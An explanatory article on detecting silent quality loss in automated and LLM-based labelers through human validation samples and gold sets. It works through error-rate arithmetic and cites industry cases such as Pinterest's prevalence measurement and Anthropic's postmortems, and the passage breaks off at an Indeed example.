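# Human review as a continuing check on automated labelers: how much is needed to detect silent degradation

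## What automated labelers do and why their quality can fall unnoticed

An automated labeler is software that sorts items, such as social media posts, products in a shop's search results, or answers from a chatbot, into categories that people have defined in writing. The label may be a yes or no, or a grade on a scale. An organisation can build a labeler by training a classifier on examples that people have labeled, or by writing instructions for a large language model (LLM).

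An LLM estimates which text is likely to follow a given text. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) explains how this becomes labeling. A prompt describes the task and the permitted labels, the item follows, and the model's most probable continuation is the label. For example, Amazon's prompt for judging search results, reproduced in *PRECISE* (2026), tells the model to act as an expert product judge, supplies a customer's query and a product's details, and asks for "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". Under the prompt's rules, a partial match is relevant, but a product that merely goes with what the customer wanted is not. Small differences in the prompt, the model's settings or the computing environment can change the labels, so the labeler is best understood as the combination of model, prompt and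 settings.

Organisations use automated labelers because they have more items than people can read, so a labeler can get worse without anybody noticing. Silent degradation is a loss of labeling quality that produces no error message and no obvious change in output. The labeler keeps returning well-formed labels at the usual speed, but more of them are wrong. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, list such "silent quality regressions" among the main problems of content moderation at scale. To detect them, an organisation needs labels from another source, which in practice means having people label a small share of the items too.

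### Three uses

Content platforms use labelers to measure how much of what people view breaks the rules. User reports are a poor guide to this because many harms go unreported and some users do not report content they went looking for, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues point out in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026). Pinterest, the image-sharing platform where they work, instead labels a sample of viewed content every day.

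Shops and search engines use labelers to judge whether a result fits a query. Wang, Whitworth and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model for Pinterest's search engine that labels 150,000 rows within 30 minutes on a single graphics processor (*LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest*). On a five-point scale, its grade matched the human grade exactly for 73.7% of query–result pairs and came within one point for 91.7%. To avoid bias, the team still relies on human labels for experiments that change the relevance ranking model. At the delivery company DoorDash, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to grade more than 100 million query–product pairs as training data for search ranking (*Joint Optimization of Relevance and Engagement in Multi-Task Ranking for E-Commerce*). On 105,000 held-out pairs, 89% of the LLM's three-level grades matched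 the human ones. The retailer Target uses an LLM to score its product recommendations every four hours, and Nesen, Reddy and colleagues (2026) credit the scores with exposing two real defects in the recommendation software (*MOSS*).

Developers also use labelers to grade other AI systems, for instance to decide whether a coding agent has done its task well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that these grades can control releases, rankings, rewards and training data. An unnoticed error can therefore affect all of these as well as the reported scores. *Who Drifted* (2026) observes that when a score falls, either the graded system or the LLM judge may have changed.

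### A drop in numbers

For example, a platform's labeler might check 20,000 posts a day against one policy. If 1,000 of them violate it, the *prevalence*, or share of posts that are violating, is 5%. If the labeler marks 900 of those 1,000 as violating, its *sensitivity*, the share of violating posts that it marks, is 90%. If it also marks 190 of the 19,000 permitted posts as violating, its *false positive rate* is 1%.

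| | Truly violating | Truly permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as violating | 900 | 190 | 1,090 |
| Marked as permitted | 100 | 18,810 | 18,910 |
| Total | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |

*Agreement* is the share of all items whose label matches the truth, which here is (900 + 18,810) / 20,000, or 98.55%. The labeler marks 5.45% of posts as violating.

If sensitivity falls to 75% overnight and nothing else changes, the labeler catches 750 violating posts and misses 250, two and a half times as many as the day before. Agreement falls only to 97.80%, and the share of posts marked as violating falls from 5.45% to 4.70%. Both figures drop by just 0.75 percentage points because the 15-point loss of sensitivity affects only the 5% of posts that are violating. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the same loss would lower them by 0.015 points. High agreement is weak reassurance in any case, because at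 5% prevalence a labeler that marked nothing would still agree with the truth on 95% of posts.

Agreement requires knowledge of the truth, which the platform does not have for most posts. It can always chart the share marked as violating. If chance were the only thing that varied from day to day, the number of marked posts would typically move by about 32, so a fall of 150 would stand out. But it would look like good news. In the notation that Dobi and colleagues use, with θ for prevalence, r for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate,

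share marked positive = rθ + f(1 − θ).

With r at 90% and f at 1%, a drop in true prevalence from 5% to about 4.2% gives the same 4.70%, so the observed rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the labeler has become less accurate or true prevalence has fallen. Real series also vary more than this example. In many policy areas at Pinterest, shifts in topic and label quality cause more of the day-to-day movement than sampling error does.

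Target monitors its automated labeler, an LLM judge, using only the judge's own scores. The monitor compares each run's scores with the average of the past 7 days, and the 7-day average with the 30-day average. Nesen and colleagues present its warnings as signs that either the judge or the recommendation system has changed. The check costs almost nothing to run, but a person still has to find out which one changed.

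### What can change

The labeler can change without any action by the organisation that uses it. Many labelers call a model on a provider's servers, and the provider can replace that model while its name and address stay the same. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers publish release notes but rarely disclose regressions, so customers have to work out the effects afterwards. A new version may be generally stricter or more lenient, as were all five updates that *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined on essay scoring. It may also rank the same items differently, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) stresses that no single correction to the scores can undo this.

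An organisation controls its own prompts, but changing one can do damage that its tests miss. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the instructions of its programming tool, Claude Code, to keep replies short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. While investigating complaints, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it removed the line four days after adding it. Claude Code is not a labeler, but a change to a labeler's prompt can cause the same problem.

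The software that runs the model can also fail, even when the model and prompt have not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One of them, which occurred only under certain configurations, sometimes discarded the most probable next piece of text. For a labeler, that text is the label, so a bug like this would corrupt labels directly. The first bug appeared on 5 August, and Anthropic began investigating late that month. Its evaluations did not detect the degradation that users reported.

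Changes in content can also lower a labeler's sensitivity, even if nobody changes the labeler. Suppose a new kind of violating post appears on the example platform and soon makes up a quarter of all violations. The labeler catches 30% of the new kind and still catches 90% of the rest. Its overall sensitivity is then 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 90% = 75%, the same fall as before.

Revising the written policy can make previously correct labels wrong. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that relies on a library of past decisions. When the policy changes, moderators search the library for cases the revision may affect, then correct the labels and the stated reasons.

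Finally, the human reviewers whose ratings are used to judge the labeler can change. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) examines human ratings of 2,611 job interviews conducted by an AI agent. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter one joined, the raw trend flattened, but adjusting for who scored each interview showed that the agent was improving. A stable team can also drift. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) follows three people who labeled tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, but the project-wide figure of 0.76 still counted as "excellent".

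### Two human checks

For the validation sample, the organisation draws recent items at random from the labeler's live work, each with a known chance of selection, and people label them. Comparing their labels with the labeler's gives an estimate of quality on current content, whatever has caused that content to change. The draw has to be random because a team that reviewed only the posts marked as violating would find the 190 false positives in the example but none of the 250 missed violations. Reviewing only the cases where two automated systems disagree would similarly miss the mistakes that both systems make.

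A validation sample alone does not show why quality fell, because a new model, a new kind of post and a stricter reviewer can all produce the same rise in disagreement. It also detects a drop slowly when violations are rare. On the example platform, 200 random posts contain about ten violating ones, of which the labeler catches nine on average before the drop and seven or eight after it. The sample also does not protect against a bad prompt on the day of release, because it measures only labels already produced.

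A gold set, which is a stored collection of items whose labels experts have agreed on, covers that last gap. The organisation can test any new prompt or model on the gold set before deploying it. It can also regularly rerun the current labeler on a fixed part of the set, called the anchor set. Because the anchor items and their labels stay the same, a lasting change in the results has to come from the labeler or the software that runs it. *Who Drifted* uses this to distinguish a change in an LLM judge from a change in the system under test.

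Because of the same property, a fixed gold set cannot detect changes in content. If the set predates the new kind of post in the example, the labeler still scores 90% on it while live sensitivity is 75%. The set can also mislead after a policy revision. Until experts relabel the items, a labeler that follows the old policy keeps its good score, and one that correctly follows the new policy appears to have got worse.

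### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest runs both checks on a system that has measured policy-violating content every day for more than a year. The system estimates prevalence, which is the share of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy. A violating post with 10,000 views therefore counts 10,000 times as much as one with a single view.

Each day the system randomly samples the viewing logs, favouring content that is widely seen or looks risky, and corrects for that preference in the estimate. An LLM that handles both images and text then labels each item using a policy prompt of roughly 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and gives a short reason and a confidence level. Dashboards show the results with 95% confidence intervals, and the system alerts the person on call when a weekly shift exceeds a set size.

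Dobi and colleagues report that the system processes more than a million items a day, about 100 times as many as under human review. Labels arrive about 15 times faster than with human review alone, at less than a tenth of the operating cost. The cost per thousand labels fell by about 95%, and studies once done monthly or quarterly became daily. Tian and colleagues report that the move to LLM labels made costs more than 30 times lower and turnaround 10 times faster. Their figures differ because they compare with a more expensive standard, the majority vote of three people on every item. All these figures come from the company, which keeps absolute prevalence and its labelers' accuracy on particular policies confidential, so outsiders can judge the savings better than the errors.

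The labels are used only for measurement and trigger no action against posts or users. This limits the harm from a wrong label, but users have no removals to appeal, so complaints cannot reveal that a labeler is failing.

Before launching a new metric, Pinterest compares the LLM's results with the majority vote of three human reviewers, and goes ahead only if the differences are within limits set for that policy. After launch, people validate a random part of each day's sample. Pinterest also periodically tests the labeler on gold sets labeled by experts. Tian and colleagues use the newest items to check whether the labeler keeps up with changing content, and they rerun the same model and prompt on an older, fixed version of the set. A marked change in results on the fixed version points to a technical cause, such as a bug in the pipeline or an unannounced change in software that the labeler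 depends on.

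## How far labels move when the model, prompt or content changes

The example platform's labeler lost 15 points of sensitivity overnight. In published tests, model changes have caused losses at least that large, although researchers rarely report sensitivity. They usually report how often the labels match human ones or how far the average score moves. Several 2026 studies kept the items and the prompt fixed and changed only the model.

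### Newer models are not always better labelers

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested 23 model versions from six product lines, including Google's Gemini Flash, OpenAI's GPT Mini, and the publicly downloadable Qwen and Llama. Each model graded the relevance of passages to search queries from 0 to 3. They counted how often the grade exactly matched the human one in two public test collections, from 2019 and 2020. They used two prompts. UMBRELA asks directly for a grade. EXAM asks the model to rate how well the passage answers a list of questions about the query, and the ratings are then converted into a grade.

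Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact matches on the 2019 collection from 55.8% to 35.6% under the UMBRELA prompt, but raised them from 39.0% to 45.1% under the EXAM prompt. Qwen's match rate under EXAM was 47.9% with version 2.5, 15.2% with version 3 and 56.4% with version 3.5. Llama improved with each new version under both prompts, while Gemini Flash improved at first and then levelled off. Repeated runs of the Gemini models gave almost identical match rates, so changes of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

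Because the direction of the change can depend on the prompt, the GPT result suggests that a prompt that suited the older model did not suit GPT-5 Mini. It does not show that GPT-5 Mini is a worse judge of relevance in general. Yu and colleagues also had an LLM classify the new errors that Gemini Flash versions made on the 2019 collection, and checked 50 of its classifications by hand. Under UMBRELA, the most common error was giving too much weight to one keyword or detail (31%). Under EXAM, it was grading slightly relevant passages as irrelevant (33%). In another 18% of the EXAM errors, the model's written reasoning was sound but its grade contradicted it.

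Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found much smaller effects. They compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax as LLM judges. The judges picked the better of two answers in three datasets of 419, 894 and 1,997 comparisons, and graded 200 answers in a fourth. Of 18 tests between neighbouring versions on the three comparison datasets, only two showed statistically significant improvements after correction for the number of tests. Both were from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size up, and in one of them accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points, though on the smallest dataset the study could easily have missed a real change of that size.

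A new version may therefore label much better, much worse or about as well as the old one, and nobody can tell which from the version number.

### Stricter and more lenient versions

*LLM Judges as Raters* examined how strictly LLMs grade student essays. It was pre-registered, so the hypotheses and analysis were fixed before data collection. Twelve judges scored 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English, at least three times each. The version comparisons use the 977 Portuguese essays, which students wrote as practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. These essays were scored from 0 to 1,000.

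| Version change | Shift in average score | Weighted kappa with human scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 → 0.25 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 → 0.38 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

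Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Correlation mainly measures whether the judge and the humans rank the essays similarly, and it ignores overall strictness. Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, but its scores correlated slightly better with the human scores. A team that tracked only correlation would have seen a small improvement. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups, the scores would have falsely shown a large decline in writing. For comparison, two trained graders' average scores on the English essays differed by about 1% of the scale.

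One pre-registered hypothesis was that strictness would shift while kappa stayed the same. The data refuted it, because kappa changed measurably in four of the five cases. The result for Llama was inconclusive.

All twelve judges ran on one hosted platform, Amazon Bedrock, so the shifts combine the effects of the model and of the software that serves it, and the study cannot separate them. The combined effect is what matters to a customer of such a platform. A model can also become unavailable, as happened when the provider withdrew the study's access to Sonnet 4 before the model had graded the English essays.

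Shifts this large can be detected with a small sample of essays if both versions score the same ones. In simulations from the study's data, each of the four larger shifts was detected at least 86% of the time with 20 essays. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100.

For a yes-or-no labeler, a shift in strictness moves sensitivity and the false positive rate in the same direction. Suppose a more lenient version lowers the example labeler's sensitivity from 90% to 75% and its false positive rate from 1% to 0.5%. It misses 150 more violating posts a day but wrongly marks 95 fewer permitted ones. Agreement falls only from 98.55% to 98.28%, a smaller drop than in the original example.

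### Changed labels behind a steady average

Even sensitivity can stay level while many labels change. Suppose a new version misses 80 of the 900 violating posts that the old one caught, and catches 80 of the 100 that the old one missed. Sensitivity is still 90%, but 160 violating posts have a different label. If the 80 new misses are all threats of violence, the platform has a serious problem that overall sensitivity does not show.

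Yu and colleagues found this pattern in real labels. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced 3.7 under UMBRELA, the match rate rose by 1.6 points on one collection and fell by 0.4 on the other, while 2.3% of all labels went from right to wrong. Llama 3.1 was clearly better than Llama 3, correcting 21.8% of labels, but it also got 6.7% wrong that Llama 3 had got right. The paper describes these right-to-wrong rates as shares of the older model's correct labels, but its match rates add up only if the right-to-wrong rates are shares of all labels. On that reading, the 28.0% reported for the change from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini means that about 48% of the previously correct labels became wrong.

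Common statistical tests can also miss label changes that cancel out. Yang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares how many items became right with how many became wrong. If the two numbers are equal, the test finds no difference, even when both are large. The lack of significant results for MiniMax therefore does not show that its labels stayed the same.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* examined which of 348 research proposals, based on submissions to machine-learning conferences, a new judge would select. Three pairs of downloadable models scored the proposals. Each model's files were fixed, so a provider could not change them during the test. The judges' settings allowed some randomness, and even the same version selected a partly different top 30% when run twice. The last column below subtracts that effect.

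| Version change | Shift in average, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% replaced | Part due to the version change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Gemma's average shift was too small to distinguish from zero, but the version change had by far the largest effect on its selection. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third, and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. These changes largely cancelled out in the average.

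The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so it could hardly tell good ones from bad, though its average suggests only a moderate move towards leniency. The selection changed by 59%, but about 45% would have changed on a rerun anyway. The problem was also hard to spot by reading the judge's output. Its written reasons still fitted each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. On a separate set of 48 code reviews, the same version still distinguished good from bad.

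The study proposes a diagnosis that takes about 200 model calls on 48 proposals, some of them known to be sound or flawed. It first checks whether the scores have collapsed onto one value, which would make the new judge unusable for the task. It then checks whether the order has changed by more than a rerun would change it, in which case the team has to rescore the old items or keep the old judge. Finally, it checks whether only the overall strictness has changed, in which case the team can correct the scores.

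The researchers set the rules after seeing data from the three model pairs, then tried them on two hosted pairs. They diagnosed the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 as a shift in strictness of 0.45 standard deviations. Rescoring a larger pool confirmed the direction of the shift but put its size at 0.73. The two versions' scores fell on opposite sides of the cut-off for 12.5% of the test proposals, compared with 33% of the pool, so the small test identified the kind of change but underestimated its effect. The researchers did not check the other pair, two DeepSeek models, against a larger pool.

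### Small prompt edits

A prompt edit can do as much damage as a new model. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, found that when prompts only implied the required output format instead of spelling it out, the number of outputs that broke the format rose from 8 to 34 out of 48, and the average score fell from 7.69 to 2.75 out of 10. The paper also had three versions of a judge score the same eight outputs, and their average scores were 0, 8 and 10. These results show how far an edit can move scores, but with so few outputs they are weak evidence of typical effects.

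When an output's format is broken, the software cannot read the label and normally raises a visible error. If the software fills in a default label instead, the failure is silent. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, in which two judges debated, the program recorded answer A whenever it could not read a first-round verdict. It did not log how often this happened, so the researchers could not tell how much of the result came from the debate. On the example platform, if the software could not read one output in six and recorded those outputs as "permitted", sensitivity would fall from 90% to 75%.

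Edits that leave the format intact can also change the labels. Nesen and colleagues at Target found that changing the prompt or response format moved their judge's AUC by about 0.04 when the judge was OpenAI's o3. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen good item above a randomly chosen bad one. They also report a material loss of quality with GPT-5 and Gemini. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the newest MiniMax release changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Imran and Zaman (2026), in *OLAF*, cite research by Baumann and colleagues in which a different prompt wording or randomness setting could reverse the outcome of an analysis.

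The effect of a prompt edit depends on the model. Paraphrasing the prompt restored some of the spread in scores from the Mistral judge that had collapsed, but made no difference to the older version. Testing a new prompt on one model is therefore weak evidence of how it will affect another. After its April 2026 incident, Anthropic committed to running a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

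### Faults on the provider's side

Hosted labelers were already changing before LLMs took over labeling. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites a 2023 study of Perspective, a service that scores how toxic a text is. The study found that Perspective's scores changed enough over time to alter the ranking of models researchers evaluated with it.

In its account of its 2025 bugs, Anthropic reported that a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers on 5 August. A routine change to traffic distribution on 29 August made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Anthropic did not say how much worse the answers were. If the example labeler had used this model and missed every violating post on the affected requests, its sensitivity would have fallen from 90% to 89.3% at first,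 and to 75.6% in the worst hour. Some customers fared worse than the average because the system tended to keep sending the same user to the same servers.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which it cannot do when its whole output is a one-word label.

Anthropic's April 2026 account describes two causes of trouble in Claude Code besides the instruction to keep replies short. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. It accepted a slight loss of quality that its tests had shown, but reversed the decision on 7 April after users objected. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The bug got through code review, automated tests and use by Anthropic's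 own staff, and the company needed more than a week to find the cause. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. None of the changes affected the API, through which other companies' software calls the model, so labelers that used it directly were unaffected.

OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding tool, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, with the Codex team, 2025) reports no single large fault and attributes the complaints to a combination of smaller problems and gradual shifts in behavior.

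### Sudden and gradual losses

A new model or prompt usually changes the labels all at once, unless the organisation or provider introduces it in stages. A fault in the serving software also starts at a particular moment but may affect few requests at first, as the routing error did. Content more often changes gradually, although an election or a violent attack can change it overnight.

*Hatevolution* (2025) measured how well fixed language models recognised hate speech from 2017 to 2022. Their F1, a score that falls with both missed and false detections, varied considerably between years. Most of the content was no newer than the models' training data, which reached 2021 or later in every case. Extra training on deliberately difficult examples did not help, and the versions of one model with more of this training scored lower.

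Suppose the new kind of violating post that the example labeler mostly misses grows as a share of all violations by 2.5 percentage points a week. Sensitivity then falls by 1.5 points a week and takes ten weeks to reach 75%, a level that a bad model update could cause in a day. A check that compares each week only with the week before would have to detect a drop of 1.5 points.

Automated monitoring can catch some of these changes without human labels. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) tested such monitors on fraud data. The monitors detected every simulated change in the inputs, but could not detect when the correct label changed and the inputs looked the same. In moderation, this happens when an ordinary word becomes a coded insult. *DriftGuard* (2026) warns of a related problem in toxicity moderation, where a model may miss more of the harmful text even though the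 overall mix of text changes little.

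## Choosing which errors to track and how large a drop matters

Human reviews give the example platform correct labels to compare with the labeler's. The team can calculate many measures of quality from this comparison, and a drop that is obvious in one can be invisible in another. The right measure depends on how the organisation uses the labels.

### Matching the measure to the use

If the platform removes every marked post, the team needs to know both the labeler's sensitivity and its *precision*, the share of marked posts that violate the policy. In the example, precision is 900 / 1,090, or 83%. If only 0.1% of posts were violating, the same labeler's precision would be 8%, so eleven of every twelve removals would be mistakes.

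If the platform only reports how common violations are, the 190 false positives and the 100 misses partly cancel, and the total is 90 posts too high. If it compares two months or two AI systems, it has to check that the error rates are the same for both, because a difference in error rates can look like a difference in how common violations are.

| Use of the labels | What to track |
|---|---|
| Removing posts or warning users | Sensitivity and precision |
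| Reporting how common violations are | False positive rate, sensitivity and the net error in the total |
| Comparing periods, products or AI systems | Whether both error rates are the same on each side |
| Checking that reviewers apply a policy consistently | Kappa |

The figures a platform already collects cannot replace measures of precision, sensitivity and prevalence. In late 2024, Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in a quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy infers in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that wrongful removals rose at least somewhat. Nobody outside Meta can calculate precision from these figures, because many people whose posts are wrongly removed never appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act does not require platforms to publish any of the three measures,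 only "indicators of accuracy" for automated moderation.

A score that combines both kinds of error is also risky because it can hide large differences in each. In tests for *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. On a test set with 62% harmful items, both models would be correct about 63% of the time at these error rates. F1 can hide such differences too. Tian and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with a single non-expert reviewer on Pinterest's adult-content gold set. With one prompt, the model's sensitivity was 22.5 points higher than the reviewer's and its false positive rate was 47.7 points higher, but its F1 was only half a point lower.

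### Agreement and kappa

Raw agreement barely moves when positives are rare, as the example showed. Cohen's kappa is a common remedy. It compares the observed agreement, p<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement p<sub>e</sub> that two labelers would reach by chance if each kept its own overall share of positive labels:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>).

In the example, the labeler marks 5.45% of posts and 5% are true violations. Chance agreement is therefore 0.0545 × 0.05 + 0.9455 × 0.95, or 90.1%. Kappa is (0.9855 − 0.901) / (1 − 0.901), or 0.85. When sensitivity falls to 75%, kappa falls to 0.76, a much clearer signal than the 0.75-percentage-point drop in agreement.

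Unfortunately, kappa also changes with prevalence. The table keeps the false positive rate at 1%.

| Prevalence | Agreement at 90% sensitivity | Kappa at 90% sensitivity | Kappa at 75% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.5% | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 98.6% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 1% | 98.9% | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 0.15 | 0.13 |

If violations dropped from 5% of posts to 1%, kappa would fall from 0.85 to 0.62 even if the labeler stayed the same. That is a bigger fall than the real loss of quality causes at 5%. Kappa can turn negative when nearly all items belong in one category. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that summarises legal reasoning, ratings of the summaries' form matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11.

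*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the largest recent comparison of agreement and kappa, tested 21 LLM judges from nine providers. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers, the judges' exact agreement with human experts was 79% to 85%, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. The gap averaged 38.6 points on MT-Bench, about 24 on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers, and about 10 on RewardBench, another collection of paired answers. The paper concludes that exact agreement greatly overstates the judges' ability and recommends reporting kappa or a similar measure as the main figure.

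The warning is sound, but chance agreement cannot explain the whole MT-Bench gap. If the three verdicts (A, B or a tie) were equally likely, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, but the study reports about 0.48. The exact-agreement figure excludes comparisons that the experts called ties, while kappa apparently includes them, so mistakes on those comparisons lower kappa but not exact agreement. On RewardBench, where the judge chooses between two answers in random order, chance agreement accounts for about 9 points of the 10-point gap.

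Consistency does not prove quality either. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when rerun, but chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time even though each answer appeared equally often in both positions. Performance on one kind of material is also a poor guide to performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so published scores cannot replace measuring a labeler on the content it labels.

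Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, reject kappa for choosing judges because it measures consistency between two labelers, and because they consider correcting for chance irrelevant when the truth is known. Their argument is the better one for monitoring a labeler against expert-checked labels, because sensitivity and the false positive rate do not change merely because violations become rarer. Kappa remains useful for comparing reviewers with one another, and Tian and colleagues use it that way at Pinterest, alongside error rates on the gold set. If reviewers agree with one another but get many gold-set items wrong, they probably share a misunderstanding of the policy.

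### How errors distort a reported total

The measured prevalence, m, is the share of posts that the labeler marks. As before, θ is the true prevalence, r the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. Caught violations contribute rθ and wrongly marked posts contribute f(1 − θ):

m = rθ + f(1 − θ).

Subtracting θ gives the error in the total:

m − θ = f(1 − θ) − (1 − r)θ.

False positives raise the labeler's count of violations, and misses lower it. When violations are rare, the labeler has far more permitted items to mark wrongly than violating ones to miss. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a policy that 0.1% of views violate and a labeler with a 0.1% false positive rate. In a million views, 1,000 violate the policy, and the labeler wrongly marks 999 of the rest. If it catches every violation, it reports 1,999, about double the true number. At 90% sensitivity, it reports 1,899.

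Lost sensitivity can lower the reported number only so far, because a labeler cannot miss more violations than exist. If sensitivity in this case fell from 90% to 50%, the reported number would fall from 1,899 to 1,499, which is closer to the true number. A labeler that caught nothing would report 999, almost exactly the true number. False positives have no such limit at low prevalence. At a false positive rate of 1%, the labeler would report 10,890 violating views, nearly eleven times the true number. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts to minimise false positives while keeping sensitivity above a set level. Its experts find that the false positives are rarely harmless content and are usually borderline under its policy, but Pinterest still counts them as errors.

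The same cancellation happens on the example platform. Before the drop, the labeler reports a prevalence of 5.45%, which is 0.45 points too high. After losing 15 points of sensitivity, it reports 4.70%, which is only 0.30 points too low. At a sensitivity of 81%, 190 misses would cancel 190 false positives, and the total would be exactly right. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a real case in which a judge made 8 false positives and 16 misses, but the reported rate was off by only 4 points. A team that publishes only a total should still track both error rates, because a labeler that makes many errors can still produce an accurate total.

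For a total based on views, the error rates have to be based on views too. If the labeler wrongly marks 1% of permitted posts but those posts get 3% of the views of permitted posts, f is 3%. Pinterest estimates both rates from a validation sample drawn and weighted in the same way as the main sample.

Comparisons over time follow from the same equation. If r and f stay constant while true prevalence changes by Δθ, the measured change is

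Δm = (r − f)Δθ.

The multiplier r − f is called Youden's J. In the example it falls from 0.89 to 0.74, so a real rise of one percentage point would show up as 0.89 points before the drop and 0.74 after it. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the judge with the highest J, or equivalently the highest balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1) / 2. In one of their cases, 83 of 1,000 test items were violations. Judge A caught 76% of them with a false positive rate of 15%, and judge B caught 57% with a rate of 8%. Judge B has higher accuracy and F1, but judge A has the higher J, at 0.61 compared with 0.49.

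However, judge A marks more items, so its measured share varies more by chance. Dividing J by the standard deviation of a single label, √(m(1 − m)), gives 1.55 for A and 1.53 for B, so the two judges would detect a small change about equally well with samples of the same size. At a prevalence of 1%, B would do better. J is a good summary of how much of a real change shows up in the measured share, but it understates the value of a low false positive rate when violations are rare.

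### Correcting the total

A team that knows r and f can solve the measured-prevalence equation for the true prevalence:

θ = (m − f) / (r − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. In the example, (5.45% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) gives the correct 5%.

In practice, the team has only estimates of m, r and f, and errors in them carry over into the result. A small error in m changes the corrected prevalence by 1 / (r − f) times as much. An error in r changes it by −θ / (r − f) times as much, and an error in f by −(1 − θ) / (r − f) times as much. If the three estimates are independent, squaring these factors and adding up gives the approximate variance:

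Var(θ̂) ≈ [Var(m) + θ² Var(r) + (1 − θ)² Var(f)] / (r − f)².

For simple random samples, the variance of an estimated share p based on n items is p(1 − p) / n. The relevant n is the number of labeled items for m, the number of truly violating items reviewed for r, and the number of truly permitted items reviewed for f.

Suppose the example platform has 20,000 automated labels and 1,000 human reviews, 50 of violating posts and 950 of permitted ones. The corrected prevalence has a standard error of 0.46 points, about as large as the 0.45-point bias that the correction removes. More than half of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate. This share grows as violations become rarer, which is why Pinterest sizes its validation samples by the number of permitted items.

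A case from the job site Indeed shows how imprecise the result can be. Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* describes a project on poor job recommendations caused by problems with work experience. The company wanted to know what share of these it could fix with information its system could already represent. If the share was high, it would improve how the system extracted and used that information. If the share was low, the system would first need new ways to represent job requirements.

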